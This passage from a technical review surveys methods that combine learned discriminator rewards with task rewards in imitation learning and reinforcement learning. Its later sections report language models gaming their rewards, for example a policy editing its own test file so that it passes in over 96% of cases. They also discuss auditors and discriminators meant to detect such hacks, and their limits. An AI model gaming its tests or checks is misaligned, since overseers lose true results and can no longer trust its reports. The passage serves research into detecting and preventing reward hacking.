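In one task, the arm had to lift two blocks off a table. The policy trained only on the task reward learned faster at first, and Zhu and colleagues write that imitation gave contradictory signals. But the policy trained on the mixed reward eventually overtook it, using a strategy that the human operators hadn't shown. As in the route example, the policy moved away from the expert's behavior, and here that helped.

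In a further test, the task reward did not make up for a badly designed discriminator. Zhu and colleagues gave the discriminator the arm's state in addition to its usual information about the objects. The policy then learned to lift a block but not to stack it, even though it was still training on the task reward. They explain that information about the arm makes the discriminator focus on irrelevant aspects of the behaviour. The result doesn't show whether the policy gamed the learned reward or got poor guidance from it.

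Zhu and colleagues didn't test whether the policy gamed the discriminator. They measured task returns, which would expose an exploit only if it hurt task performance.

Kang, Jie and Feng (2018), in *Policy Optimization with Demonstrations*, had the same aim of helping the policy explore. Their method, POfD, trains the policy on

r_task − λ log(1 − D)

where λ sets the strength of the imitation. Apart from an overall scale, this is the additive reward with w = 1/(1 + λ), so λ = 0.1 corresponds to w = 0.909. In simulated locomotion tasks with sparse rewards, POfD outperformed five other methods and came close to policies trained on a detailed task reward.

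Kang and colleagues describe this as dynamic reward shaping, but it isn't potential-based and can change the best policy. They mention an earlier method by Brys and colleagues (2015) that uses Gaussian distributions to build a potential function from the demonstrations. If such a reward really is potential-based, its errors may still waste training time, but they can't change which policy is best.

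POfD does come with a guarantee of another sort. It assumes that, early in training, the expert's actions are better than the policy's by at least δ on average. The lower bound on the updated policy's task return then contains two terms that involve the expert:

δ/(1 − γ) − 8γβε/(1 − γ)²

Here β is the largest Jensen-Shannon divergence, over all states, between the policy's and the expert's choice of action, and ε is the largest amount by which any action is better or worse than the expert's usual behaviour. With γ = 0.99, δ = 0.1 and ε = 1, the first term is 10, and the second is larger when β exceeds about 0.00013. The policy would have to be almost identical to the expert for the bound to guarantee any benefit from the demonstrations.

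The guarantee also doesn't rule out gaming, because β is the true divergence, not the discriminator's estimate of it. A policy that exploits an error in the discriminator can earn a high learned reward while β stays large.

### Mixing to make driving safer or faster

In driving, designers can often name a few things the policy should or shouldn't do, even if they can't write a complete reward. Li, Song and Ermon (2017), in *InfoGAIL*, added a simple reward for such things to adversarial imitation, to build in prior knowledge and let the policy do better than an imperfect expert. They call this reward augmentation.

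In a racing simulator, they gave the policy a bonus for driving faster and measured how far it drove before a collision or the end of the simulation. They then removed one component at a time:

| Method | Average distance |
|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 702 |
| GAIL | 914 |
| InfoGAIL without the replay buffer | 1,031 |
| InfoGAIL without the speed bonus | 1,124 |
| InfoGAIL with GAIL's original loss | 1,178 |
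| InfoGAIL | 1,227 |
| Human expert | 1,204 |

With the bonus, the policy drove 9% farther and surpassed the human. But a faster car covers more distance in the same time, so this measure partly reflects the speed that the bonus already rewarded. The replay buffer made almost twice as much difference as the bonus.

Li and colleagues didn't measure gaming, but they observed something close to it. In another experiment, the human drivers overtook a car sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right. A policy trained with plain GAIL overtook on the right and then swung suddenly to the left. Li and colleagues attribute this to the discriminator, which scored individual state-action pairs, so the policy could score well even if the whole manoeuvre didn't look human.

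A task reward might not have prevented the swerving. In the overtaking experiments, the added reward was a constant for every step that the car stayed on the road without crashing. A swerve doesn't reduce that reward unless it causes an accident. InfoGAIL instead gave the policy an extra input that selects a driving style, and rewarded it for making the selected style recognisable from its behaviour. This largely separated the two ways of overtaking.

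*Simulating Emergent Properties of Human Driving Behavior* (Bhattacharyya, Phillips and colleagues, 2019) used penalties to make simulated traffic safer and more realistic. Its method, RAIL, controls 100 cars in scenes taken from recordings of a California highway. A car receives a penalty of R for colliding or leaving the road and R/2 for braking hard. If several of these happen at once, only the largest penalty applies.

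Of the penalties tested, which went up to 5,000, R = 2,000 worked best when a penalty began abruptly. When the penalties for leaving the road and braking rose gradually, 1,000 worked best. Both versions led to fewer collisions, less driving off the road and less hard braking than the same kind of imitation learning without penalties.

Those improvements are unsurprising, since the penalties targeted these events. More informatively, the cars' positions and speeds also came closer to the recordings, as did the number of lane changes and the gaps between cars, which had no penalties or bonuses of their own. Bhattacharyya and colleagues selected the best of three trained policies for each setting and didn't measure gaming.

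With R = 2,000, an exploit that involves a single step in collision must gain more than 2,000 in learned reward to be worthwhile. Over a 200-step episode, that is an average of more than 10 per step. But even in the gradual version, the collision penalty applies only when the distance to another car is zero. Driving a few centimetres behind another car incurs no penalty unless it leads to a collision or hard braking. The realistic gaps between cars suggest that the policies didn't generally do this, and that the learned reward covered what the penalties left out.

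RAIL's theory also shows that mixing in a penalty doesn't move the optimum if the expert never does what the designers forbid. A policy that matches the expert then incurs no penalty, so perfect imitation is still the best solution. The discriminator can make its most damaging overestimates on behaviour missing from the demonstrations, so penalties are most useful there.

If the expert sometimes does what the designers forbid, the policy can't reproduce that part of the demonstrations. For instance, human drivers occasionally brake hard, and a strong penalty for hard braking would make simulated drivers do so less often. This could matter for testing autonomous cars, RAIL's intended use, because the simulated traffic would contain too few emergencies.

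### Mixing to control style

In animation, the task reward specifies what a character should do and the learned reward specifies how it should move. Peng, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *AMP*, introduced the standard method, adversarial motion priors. Its discriminator scores a change from one body position to the next. It learns to output 1 for recorded movements and −1 for the policy's, and the learned reward for a score d is

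max(0, 1 − 0.25(d − 1)²)

The ideal score is 2D* − 1, where D* is the ideal probability that the movement came from the recordings. The reward is then 1 − (1 − D*)², which is 0.19 at D* = 0.1, 0.75 at 0.5 and 0.99 at 0.9.

This formula limits the gain from gaming the discriminator more tightly than GAIL's does. Once the policy imitates faithfully, an exploit can raise the imitation reward by at most 0.25 per step. With equal weights, it therefore increases the total reward only if it lowers the task reward by less than 0.25 per step. Pushing the discriminator's score far above 1 doesn't help, because the imitation reward falls as the score rises past 1 and reaches zero at a score of 3.

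Peng and colleagues weighted the task reward and the learned reward at 0.5 each for every task. A humanoid that had to follow changing target speeds and directions earned a task return of 0.90 out of 1 when the recordings included walking, jogging and running. With recordings of walking only, it earned 0.46, because it didn't run at higher target speeds. The policy imitated the recordings well rather than gaming the discriminator, and the task reward was too weak to make it depart from them.

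Imitation failed most clearly when Peng and colleagues trained policies on the learned reward alone. One character held a fixed pose on the ground instead of rolling, and another shuffled forwards instead of doing a front flip. Adding joint and body velocities to the discriminator's input largely solved the first problem. The shuffling remained, with an average joint position error of 0.425 metres, compared with 0.278 metres for a method that follows the recording directly.

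Episode length may explain the shuffling. AMP's reward is never negative, and in most tasks an episode ends if the character falls, so a policy can collect more reward by staying upright longer.

Example:

With a discount factor of 0.99, a character that shuffles for a full 20-second episode of 600 steps at D = 0.1 earns a discounted return of 19.0. One that attempts a flip and falls after 20 steps earns only 18.2, even if every step before the fall gets the maximum reward.

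A task reward for moving forwards wouldn't help here, because the shuffling character also moves forwards. The designers would need a reward for turning over in the air, which is the kind of handwritten description that AMP is meant to make unnecessary.

AMP's successors mostly keep the weighted sum, also to produce natural movement. *Manipulate as Human* (2025) applies it to robot manipulation, with weights set by hand before training. For humanoid robots that interact with objects, *PhysHSI* (2025) adds a third term that discourages excessive joint forces and speeds. *Towards Adaptive Humanoid Control via Multi-Behavior Distillation and Reinforced Fine-Tuning* (2025) simply adds the task and style rewards, with separate discriminators for walking and for recovering from a fall. *DAMP* (2026) adjusts the balance between the two rewards during training.

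Task rewards for humanoid robots can be much more detailed than a success bonus. *Unified Walking, Running, and Recovery for Humanoids via State-Dependent Adversarial Motion Priors* (2026) uses a task reward that covers speed, smoothness and posture and penalizes falling and wasting energy. With a detailed reward, a policy that exploits the discriminator by standing still or falling over loses task reward immediately. An exploit is also less likely to earn the same reward as a failed attempt at the task.

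A policy can do the task well and still imitate badly. Peng and colleagues warn that a policy trained on many recordings tends to copy only a few of them, a problem known as mode collapse. *T-GMP* (2026) likewise warns that with AMP's standard design, distinct movement styles can merge into one when they all suit the same task. If each style completes the task equally well, the policy loses no task reward by dropping all but one.

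Two papers address this by changing the discriminator rather than the weights. *T-GMP* gives its discriminator information about the terrain, so a movement has to suit the ground under the robot. *ADP* (2026) uses a discriminator that scores short windows of motion instead of single transitions. In principle, this could also detect a manoeuvre like the sudden swerve, where each moment looks normal but the sequence doesn't.

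### Adjusting the weight automatically

*Constrained Style Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations under Task Optimality* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when the demonstrations don't suit the task. The demonstrations were recordings of a humanoid moving on flat ground, but the robot also had to climb stairs and cross stepping stones. With the task and imitation rewards each given a fixed weight of 0.5, the policy imitated the recordings well but failed on both the stairs and the stepping stones. Policies trained on the task reward alone completed the tasks but moved less like the recordings.

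ConsMimic doesn't fix the task reward's weight, w. The policy maximises the style reward on condition that its task return stays above a fraction α of the best return so far. It first trains on the task reward alone to get an initial value for that best return. After that, the algorithm raises w when the task return falls below the limit and lowers it when the return is above. The algorithm also puts the two rewards' training signals on a common scale before combining them, so the designers don't have to balance their sizes by hand.

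Across six tasks with five random seeds each, ConsMimic's task rewards were close to those of policies trained on the task alone. It also imitated better than every fixed-weight policy that could do the tasks. Wen and colleagues measured imitation by the distance between the policy's movements and the recorded ones, after aligning them in time. This distance doesn't depend on the discriminator, so if the learned reward rose while the distance grew, that would be a sign of gaming. They used the distance to compare methods, and their aim was to protect the task from poor demonstrations.

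The same mechanism would deter some exploits without anyone having to know a or b.

Example:

For example, if the best task return so far is 100 and α is 0.9, the limit is 90. If an exploit lowers the task return to 60, the algorithm raises w, and the exploit becomes less and less rewarding. If an exploit lowers the return only to 95, the return is still above the limit, so w doesn't rise and the policy is still rewarded for the exploit.

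An exploit that doesn't lower the task reward never triggers the limit. Wen and colleagues found that some policies repeated only part of the walking cycle, and they addressed this by adding mirrored copies of the movements to the discriminator's data and averaging the reward over both versions. The limit also fails on sparse-reward tasks if the policy never succeeds while it trains on the task reward alone, because the best return so far is then zero and every exploit satisfies the condition.

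## Can a discriminator keep the policy from gaming a flawed task reward?

A discriminator can discourage a policy from gaming a flawed task reward if the exploit is rare in the demonstrations and shows up in the discriminator's input. The exploit then gets a low learned reward, which offsets some or all of the extra task reward. In tests on a music model and on language models, gaming fell sharply, although the music model still needed handwritten rules.

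### Repetitive chords in live accompaniment

In *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction*, Wu, Brade and colleagues introduced GAPT, which trains a policy to play chords alongside a musician's melody. The policy chooses each chord before receiving the melody note that the chord will accompany, so it must anticipate the melody and recover from wrong guesses.

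The policy first learns to copy the chords of recorded songs. Reinforcement learning then trains it on a task reward with two parts. Other networks score how well the chords fit the melody, and four rules penalise badly formed output, too much silence, stopping early, and playing the same chord more than four times in a row.

The policy can exploit this reward by cycling through a few simple chords that fit most melodies. A musician who played with a policy trained this way complained of getting the same two chords over and over, which the rule against repeating a single chord doesn't prevent.

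GAPT adds a discriminator that learns to tell the policy's chord sequences from recorded ones using only the chords, not the melody. The policy's reward is the equally weighted sum of the melody score, the penalties and −log(1 − D).

For the first 200 policy updates, the discriminator trains once every five policy updates. After that, it trains only when the learned reward, averaged over the last three policy updates, exceeds 1.0. A single sample has a reward of 1.0 when D = 0.632, but the average reward can exceed 1.0 even when the average D is lower. If half the samples have D = 0.1 and the other half have D = 0.85, the average reward is 1.001 but the average D is only 0.475.

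Wu and colleagues chose this schedule because a discriminator that learns too quickly gives the policy little useful reward. The discriminator was frozen for most of the last 800 policy updates, training only 27 times. A policy that matches the recordings at D = 0.5 earns 0.693, and it could raise its learned reward by 44% before the discriminator trained again.

### How much the discriminator helped

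The table shows results on test songs and on songs from a collection the policy never trained on. Harmony is the share of time steps where the melody note belongs to the chord. Diversity is the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct patterns a set of chord sequences contains. ReaLchords is an earlier method with a similar task reward and no discriminator.

| System | Harmony, test songs | Diversity, test songs | Harmony, new collection | Diversity, new collection |
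|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying only | 0.368 | 29.5 | 0.362 | 16.4 |
| ReaLchords | 0.484 | 21.0 | 0.475 | 8.4 |
| GAPT without the discriminator | 0.476 | 20.8 | 0.447 | 8.0 |
| GAPT | 0.497 | 26.6 | 0.470 | 11.3 |
| Original chords | 0.727 | 27.9 | 0.784 | 11.0 |

On the test songs, reinforcement learning without the discriminator improved harmony but cut diversity by 29%. Adding the discriminator restored about two thirds of the lost diversity. Across three training runs, diversity rose by an average of 4.6, about three times the larger of the two standard deviations. Harmony rose by 0.020 with a standard deviation of 0.017, so that gain may be due to chance.

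Higher diversity isn't always better. On the new collection, the copying policy's chords were far more diverse than the original chords, but they harmonized poorly, which suggests that some of the variety came from mistakes. GAPT's diversity was close to that of the original chords.

A policy could also inflate the harmony measure by playing chords with more notes, since these are more likely to include the melody note. On the test songs, GAPT's chords averaged 3.18 distinct notes, compared with 3.00 without the discriminator and 3.28 in the original songs. GAPT's chords therefore weren't unusually dense, but the extra notes could explain part of its small gain in harmony.

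The discriminator also increased diversity when a version of GRPO replaced the original reinforcement learning algorithm, from 16.9 to 26.6 on the test songs. It also helped when a second model improvised the melody and adapted to the chords, raising harmony from 0.540 to 0.648 and diversity from 5.7 to 12.9. In that test, the copying policy had almost the same harmony as GAPT (0.650) and much higher diversity (18.1), which Wu and colleagues attribute to the melody model being trained to accommodate it.

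Twelve experienced musicians then played with GAPT, ReaLchords and the copying policy without knowing which was which. GAPT got the highest average ratings for how well the harmony matched, how quickly the system adapted and how much control the musician felt. Its lead over ReaLchords was statistically significant for adaptation speed and control but not for harmony.

This study compares complete systems, so it can't show how much the discriminator contributed. ReaLchords trained on only one of GAPT's three song collections and had no bonus for varied choices. The musicians didn't play with the version of GAPT that lacked only the discriminator.

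### An exploit that the discriminator didn't stop

When Wu and colleagues removed all four rule penalties but kept the discriminator, the policy gamed the remaining rewards. It produced invalid sequences, including some that broke the required pattern of a start marker followed by hold markers for each chord.

This failure is surprising because the discriminator received the whole chord sequence, and valid recordings don't contain such errors. The discriminator may have trained too rarely to correct the exploit, or the exploit's reward from the melody score may have outweighed the discriminator's penalty. Wu and colleagues don't say which. Restoring only the penalty for invalid output brought harmony back to 0.488 and diversity to 25.1.

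Doubling the weight of the learned reward didn't improve the result either. It lowered harmony from 0.497 to 0.456 and diversity from 26.6 to 26.3. Giving the discriminator the melody as well as the chords lowered diversity to 23.5. Wu and colleagues suspect this made it easier for the discriminator to memorise particular songs.

### Paying the learned reward only for outputs that pass

In *Right in the Right Way*, published in July 2026, Damani, Puri and colleagues introduced VARL, a method for language models with an automatic task check. VARL multiplies the two rewards:

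r = 1[y passes the check] · D(φ(y), x)

Here x is the prompt and y is the policy's output. The function φ selects what the discriminator receives, such as the final code without the reasoning before it. The reward is 0 if the output fails and D if it passes.

For a given prompt, the expected reward is the product of two factors:

E[r] = α · A

The pass rate is α, and A is the average of D. Damani and colleagues define A over all the policy's outputs, but the equation is generally exact only if A is an average over the outputs that pass.

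Example:

A policy writes short bug fixes half the time and long ones half the time. Short fixes pass 20% of the time and have D = 0.8, while long fixes pass 80% of the time and have D = 0.2. The expected reward is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. This equals the pass rate, 0.5, times the average D among passing fixes, 0.32. Using the average D over all fixes, 0.5, would incorrectly give 0.25.

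With an ideal discriminator, A = 1/2 − Δ/4. Here Δ is the Vincze-Le Cam divergence between the demonstrations and the passing outputs:

Δ = Σ (ρ_E − ρ_π)² / (ρ_E + ρ_π)

In this formula, ρ_E is the share of demonstrations that have a given set of features, and ρ_π is the share of passing outputs that have it. Δ is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 2 if they don't overlap. A policy that always passes therefore has an expected reward of 0.5 if it matches the demonstrations and 0 if none of its outputs has a set of features found in the demonstrations.

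Using D as the learned reward matters when the learned reward is multiplied by the task reward. The AIRL reward is −1.386 at D = 0.2, so a correct but unusual output would earn less than a failed one. GAIL's reward avoids this but has no upper limit, whereas D always lies between 0 and 1.

Damani and colleagues say that the gate makes correctness the primary objective. The gate gives failed outputs no reward, but the policy can still increase its average reward by giving up some correctness. A pass rate of 60% with A = 0.45 gives an average reward of 0.27, while 80% with A = 0.30 gives only 0.24.

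### Bug fixes and stories

Damani and colleagues tested VARL on three tasks. In two of them, the main problem was that the task reward left out something the designers wanted.

The first task was fixing bugs in Python programs, with human fixes as demonstrations and unit tests as the task check. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the tests made a 7-billion-parameter model more accurate, but the model tended to rewrite the whole program despite instructions not to. VARL raised accuracy from 50% to 65%, about as high as ordinary reinforcement learning did, and kept its edits about as small as the human ones. Training on the discriminator's reward alone also produced small edits but didn't improve accuracy, so the size of human edits was evidently easier to learn than their correctness.

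In the second task, the policy earned a reward when a language model preferred its story to a human one. Damani and colleagues used a different language model for the final evaluation. VARL raised the win rate from 2% to 22%. Ordinary reinforcement learning had a slightly higher win rate, but more than half of its stories had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of the human stories. About 30% of its stories were also overwritten, compared with almost none from the other methods.

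For VARL's stories, the discriminator received short descriptions of plot, characters and style instead of the full text. When it received the full text, it relied heavily on length. The policy's story length then swung widely during training, and the task reward was lower. The descriptions prevented this, but they came from the same language model that judged the stories during training. A story that misled this model could raise both the task reward and the discriminator's reward.

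### A test file that the policy can edit

The third task measures gaming directly. *Countdown-Code* (2026) introduced it to give researchers a task where the reward is easy to game but true success is easy to check. In ordinary mathematics problems, matching the right answer is almost the same as solving the problem, so a policy has little to exploit.

The policy gets three or four numbers and has to combine them to reach a target, using each number once. For example, given 2, 29 and 54 and a target of 56, it can answer 54/2 + 29. The policy returns two files, one with its solution and one with the test, which it is supposed to leave unchanged. The task reward runs the returned solution against the returned test, so a policy can pass by editing the test to accept anything. The true reward uses the original test, and a hack is an output that passes the returned test but fails the original.

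Damani and colleagues first trained a 3-billion-parameter policy to copy demonstrations from OpenAI's o4-mini. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the task reward then led the policy to hack that reward in more than 96% of cases. With VARL, it hacked in 1% of cases, and its true accuracy rose from 20% to 60%, close to that of a policy trained on the true reward.

Hacking with VARL rose briefly around step 30 and then fell almost to zero. Damani and colleagues suggest that once hacks became common, the discriminator learned to recognise them as the policy's outputs. Retraining can correct exploits of the discriminator itself in the same way.

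### Why a KL penalty didn't help

With the usual safeguard, a penalty for moving away from its starting point, the policy maximises

average reward − β · KL(policy ‖ starting policy)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Damani and colleagues tried β = 0, 0.001 and 0.01 on Countdown-Code, and ordinary reinforcement learning gamed the test file more than 96% of the time at every setting. On the story task, a stronger penalty kept the stories somewhat closer to human ones but lowered the win rate, and VARL's stories were still closer.

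Their explanation is that the penalty applies to individual tokens, while hacking is a property of the whole output. But the expected sum of the token-level terms is exactly the KL divergence between the two policies' distributions over complete outputs. The small size of the penalties may be a better explanation.

Example:

A starting policy hacks the task reward 1% of the time and passes honestly 20% of the time. A new policy always hacks, using each hack with the same relative frequency as the starting policy does. Its KL divergence from the starting policy is log 100 = 4.605, so the KL penalty is 0.046 at β = 0.01. Its average task reward is 1, at least 0.79 higher than the starting policy's.

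A stronger penalty might have reduced hacking, but it can't distinguish hacks from honest solutions. For a given prompt, the ideal policy under the penalty multiplies the starting probability of every passing output by the same factor, e^(1/β), relative to failing outputs. If honest solutions were initially 20 times as common as hacks, they remain 20 times as common in the ideal policy at any β. In practice, hacks almost completely replaced honest solutions, perhaps because editing the test works for every prompt, while each arithmetic problem needs its own solution.

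*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves a more general limit on such penalties. When a task check accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones, the training record, including all the outputs, rewards and gradients, has the same distribution whichever of the accepted answers are correct. So no method that uses only this record, including a KL penalty, can guarantee fewer hacks without also risking a loss of correct answers.

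Their analysis also describes a feedback loop that could explain the takeover. As hacks make up more of the passing outputs, they contribute more to the policy's updates, which can make them even more common.

Avoiding this limit requires information about correctness from outside the check. Moya and colleagues get this information by auditing accepted answers to see whether they are correct. They trained a small language model to replace digits according to rules, with a check that examined only the last two digits. After ordinary reinforcement learning, the model passed the check on 99.4% of test prompts but was correct on only 2.2%. With their audit-based correction, it was correct on 97.2% when they audited every accepted answer and on 95.2% when they audited a quarter.

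Demonstrations can also supply outside information, but only indirectly, because they show what an expert does rather than which of the policy's outputs are right. A discriminator can therefore use demonstrations to reduce hacking only if correct outputs resemble them more than hacks do.

To keep a policy close to a base policy, penalising differences between their occupancy measures may work better than the usual KL penalty on their action probabilities. The choice matters when a single wrong action changes everything that follows, as in the cliff example. Laidlaw and colleagues compared the two penalties in simulated environments with hackable rewards, using a GAIL-style discriminator to estimate the occupancy differences. The occupancy penalty gave better true performance in every environment. The discriminator compares the policy with the base policy, so it needs no demonstrations, but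 the base policy has to behave acceptably.

In this approach, a strong enough penalty makes the penalised objective a lower bound on the improvement in true reward. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) gives the required strength as λ = σ√(1 − c²), where σ is the standard deviation of the flawed reward and c is its correlation with the true reward, both under the base policy. With c = 0.6, λ is 0.8σ, and with c = 0.9 it is 0.44σ. In practice, designers don't know c exactly, because they can't measure the true reward.

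### Additive and gated rewards compared

Damani and colleagues also tried adding the two rewards with equal weights instead of multiplying them. This made little difference to bug fixing but left Countdown-Code much more vulnerable to reward hacking.

Example:

The discriminator recognises every hack and gives it D = 0. Honest attempts have D = 0.5 and succeed 20% of the time.

| Behaviour | Additive reward | Gated reward |
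|---|---|---|
| Edit the test | 1 + 0 = 1 | 1 × 0 = 0 |
| Attempt the problem honestly | 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7 | 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 |

Even with a perfect discriminator, a hack receives a higher additive reward than an honest attempt until the policy solves more than half the problems. With the gated reward, honest attempts receive more from the start. This comparison covers only the case where the task and learned rewards have equal weight in the sum. If the learned reward counted twice as much, an honest attempt would receive 1.2 and a hack would still receive 1.

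The gate is weaker on hard problems because an honest failure earns no reward. If honest attempts succeed 20% of the time at D = 0.5, a hack earns more reward on average whenever its D is above 0.1. At a 1% success rate, that threshold falls to 0.005. The discriminator therefore has to identify hacks with the most confidence on the problems where honest attempts are least likely to succeed.

Standard GRPO can make this worse because it divides by the group's standard deviation. If a group of eight outputs contains one hack with D = 0.01 and seven failures, the hack gets the same boost as it would with D = 1. VARL uses a version of GRPO without this division, so the boost stays small.

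*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes another gated method. A language model is first trained to exploit a fixed reward model, while a classifier, the auditor, is trained to distinguish exploits from good answers. A new policy then trains on the reward model's score multiplied by the auditor's output raised to a power γ. With γ = 3, an answer the auditor scores at 0.89 keeps 70% of its reward, while one scored at 0.21 keeps less than 1%.

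On a coding task where the policy could exploit visible tests, Beigi and colleagues report these results for an 8-billion-parameter model:

| Training | Gamed the tests | Solved held-out tests |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 3.8% | 31.6% |
| Reinforcement learning | 56.9% | 37.1% |
| With a KL penalty | 43.7% | 34.8% |
| With the auditor | 18.4% | 38.4% |

In this case the KL penalty did reduce gaming, but the policy also solved fewer problems. The auditor did better on both measures, although gaming was still almost five times as common as before reinforcement learning. The auditor is frozen while the new policy trains. Beigi and colleagues argue that this is safe because the auditor was previously trained against a model that tried to evade it, but they don't rule out that the policy found exploits the auditor had missed. Raising γ too far also suppresses good answers.

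### When the demonstrations contain the exploit

In Countdown-Code, 10% of the demonstrations were hacks. Moya and colleagues note that the Countdown-Code research found that reinforcement learning can amplify hacks a model learned in earlier fine-tuning. In VARL, the discriminator also learns from these demonstrations to accept some hacking as typical of the expert.

Suppose the discriminator is ideal but receives only whether an output is a hack. If hacks make up a share h of the policy's passing outputs, the gated rewards are

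D(hack) = 0.1 / (0.1 + h)

D(honest) = 0.9 / (0.9 + 1 − h)

| Hacks among the policy's passing outputs | Reward for a hack | Reward for an honest solution |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.167 | 0.643 |
| 10% | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1% | 0.909 | 0.476 |

When the policy hacks half the time, an honest solution earns almost four times as much reward as a hack. When it hacks 1% of the time, a hack earns nearly twice as much as an honest solution, because the policy is hacking less often than the demonstrations do. This discriminator would therefore pull the policy towards the demonstrations' hacking rate of 10%.

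The incentive to hack is even stronger once failed attempts are counted. If honest attempts succeed 60% of the time, which is VARL's final accuracy, honest attempts and hacks have the same average reward when hacks make up about 21% of the passing outputs. That reward is 0.32, which for an honest attempt is 0.6 × 0.533.

The same calculation makes the brief rise in hacking unsurprising. At the initial success rate of about 20%, with hacks at 1% of passing outputs, a hack would earn a reward of 0.909 and an honest attempt 0.095. The later fall to 1%, rather than to 10% or more, is harder to explain. Damani and colleagues' explanation, that the discriminator recognises common hacks, accounts for the end of the spike but not for why hacking stayed below its rate in the demonstrations.

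Some details of the training suggest possible reasons:

- The discriminator received both complete files. If o4-mini edited the test differently from the policy, the discriminator could score the policy's hacks low and still accept the demonstrations' hacks.
- Half of the policy samples in each discriminator batch came from a random selection of all past passing outputs, which kept examples from the spike. But if 1% of the newest outputs were hacks, more than 19% of the stored ones would have to be hacks for hacking to earn less than an honest solution. The run lasted about 117 steps, so a brief spike probably wouldn't have been enough.
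- The discriminator stopped training whenever it classified at least 80% of the latest batch correctly. This may have preserved a low score for hacks for a while after the spike.
- If the policy hacks 1% of the time, only about 8% of its groups of eight outputs contain a hack, so it gets few chances to learn that hacking pays. Yet hacks were presumably also uncommon before the spike, and the policy learned to use them then.

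The first explanation seems the most likely, and comparing the discriminator's scores for the policy's hacks with its scores for o4-mini's hacks would be an easy test. If it is correct, the low rate may not last, because a policy that learned to edit the test the way o4-mini does could earn a high reward again. Training for longer, or with a larger share of hacks in the demonstrations, would show how much contamination the method can tolerate.

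Damani and colleagues say VARL won't always prevent reward hacking. Their engineering reduced the instability of adversarial training but didn't eliminate it, and the results depend on which features the discriminator receives. They leave noisy task checks and small sets of demonstrations to future work. No independent group appears to have replicated GAPT or VARL.

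## How can gaming be detected, and what if the policy is more capable than the discriminator?

To detect gaming, designers need evidence not used in training, such as a true task score, a new discriminator or human inspection. Training curves are not enough, because a discriminator output near 0.5 is compatible with both success and failure. Most available tests also assume that the judge can recognise a failure, which is doubtful if the policy is more capable than the judge.

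### What an output near 0.5 can mean

An ideal discriminator outputs 0.5 everywhere once the policy matches the expert. A real one may also do so because it can't represent the difference or doesn't receive the relevant information. Or the policy may have changed since the discriminator last trained, and now produces behaviour that the old discriminator wrongly accepts. Two further training runs can help to separate these cases:

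| Cause of the output near 0.5 | After retraining the same discriminator | After training a more capable one |
|---|---|---|
| The policy matches the expert | Still near 0.5 | Still near 0.5 |
| The discriminator is too weak | Still near 0.5 | Separates the two, if its input shows the difference |
| The discriminator is out of date | Separates the two | Separates the two |

The discriminator's average output can also hide a problem. If half of the policy's attempts are exploits with D = 0.9 and the other half are clumsy failures with D = 0.1, the average is 0.5. Some training schedules also hold the output near 0.5, which may be what happened in the Klask study, even though the policy played badly.

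### Training a new discriminator

The most direct check is to train a new classifier on the finished policy:

1. Freeze the policy and record new behaviour.
2. Divide the expert's and the policy's episodes into a training set and a test set. Whole episodes have to stay together, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical.
3. Train classifiers of increasing size on the training set.
4. Measure how often each one identifies the source correctly on the test set, with equal numbers of expert and policy samples.

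The best accuracy that any classifier can reach is

accuracy = ½ + ½ · TV, where TV = ½ Σ |ρ_E − ρ_π|

TV is the total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. A classifier accuracy of 60% implies a distance of at least 0.2, apart from sampling error. An accuracy of 50% doesn't show that the distributions are identical, since a larger classifier might still find a difference.

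Rare exploits are hard to detect this way. If a policy matches the expert in 99% of its outputs and uses an exploit in the other 1%, even a perfect classifier is right only 50.5% of the time. Distinguishing 50.5% from chance by two standard errors takes about 40,000 independent test samples. A more efficient check is to read the outputs that the new classifier most confidently attributes to the policy, because an ideal classifier would be most confident about the exploits.

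High accuracy doesn't prove gaming either, because the new classifier may be using a difference in lighting or formatting that is irrelevant to the task.

### Which measurements track true performance

On benchmarks, researchers can measure the true reward. Measuring VARL's 1% hack rate, for instance, required the original test file. But even a true score can mislead when it rewards survival. In tasks where longer episodes usually meant better behaviour, Orsini and colleagues found that, without an absorbing state, GAIL's reward did much better than the alternatives. Its advantage disappeared when they added one, so much of the earlier success came from reward bias rather than imitation.

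Designers usually have no true score outside benchmarks. In *Hyperparameter Selection for Imitation Learning*, Hussenot, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2021) tested what designers could use instead. They trained more than 10,000 policies on nine simulated tasks, five in locomotion and four with a robotic hand. They used behavioural cloning, adversarial imitation and PWIL, which rewards a policy for staying close to the demonstrations without using a discriminator.

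Hussenot and colleagues then simulated designers who had no access to the true reward. Each designer drew 25 of 100 training configurations at random and picked the policy that did best on a substitute measure. The researchers scored the chosen policy on the true reward and repeated the procedure 100 times.

| Substitute measure | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| State divergence | The states that the policy and the expert visit | Best for all three methods |
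| Action error | The policy's and the expert's actions in the expert's states | At least 75% of the expert's score in some cases |
| Support estimate | How familiar the policy's behaviour is to a network trained on the demonstrations | Good for locomotion, worse for the robotic hand |
| Learned return | The total learned reward in an episode | Poor, and for adversarial imitation usually worse than action error |

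The state divergence is a Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far, on average, the states in one set would have to move to match the other set. When Hussenot and colleagues used it to choose both the method and its settings, the selected policies scored about as well as the expert in both groups of tasks.

One possible explanation for the poor result for the learned return is that the reward function keeps changing, which makes values from different runs or different times hard to compare. In *Expert Proximity as Surrogate Rewards for Single Demonstration Imitation Learning* (2024), the learned return on three simulated robots rose and then fell over 3 million steps, but the true return did not follow that pattern. The paper suggests that the discriminator was becoming more accurate. A falling learned return is therefore not a reliable sign of a worsening policy.

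Success on one task is also a poor predictor of success on another. In adversarial imitation, settings chosen on the Hopper task reached 119% of the expert's score there but only 6% on the simulated humanoid. A random policy scores zero on this scale. Orsini and colleagues add that results with demonstrations from trained policies poorly predict results with human demonstrations.

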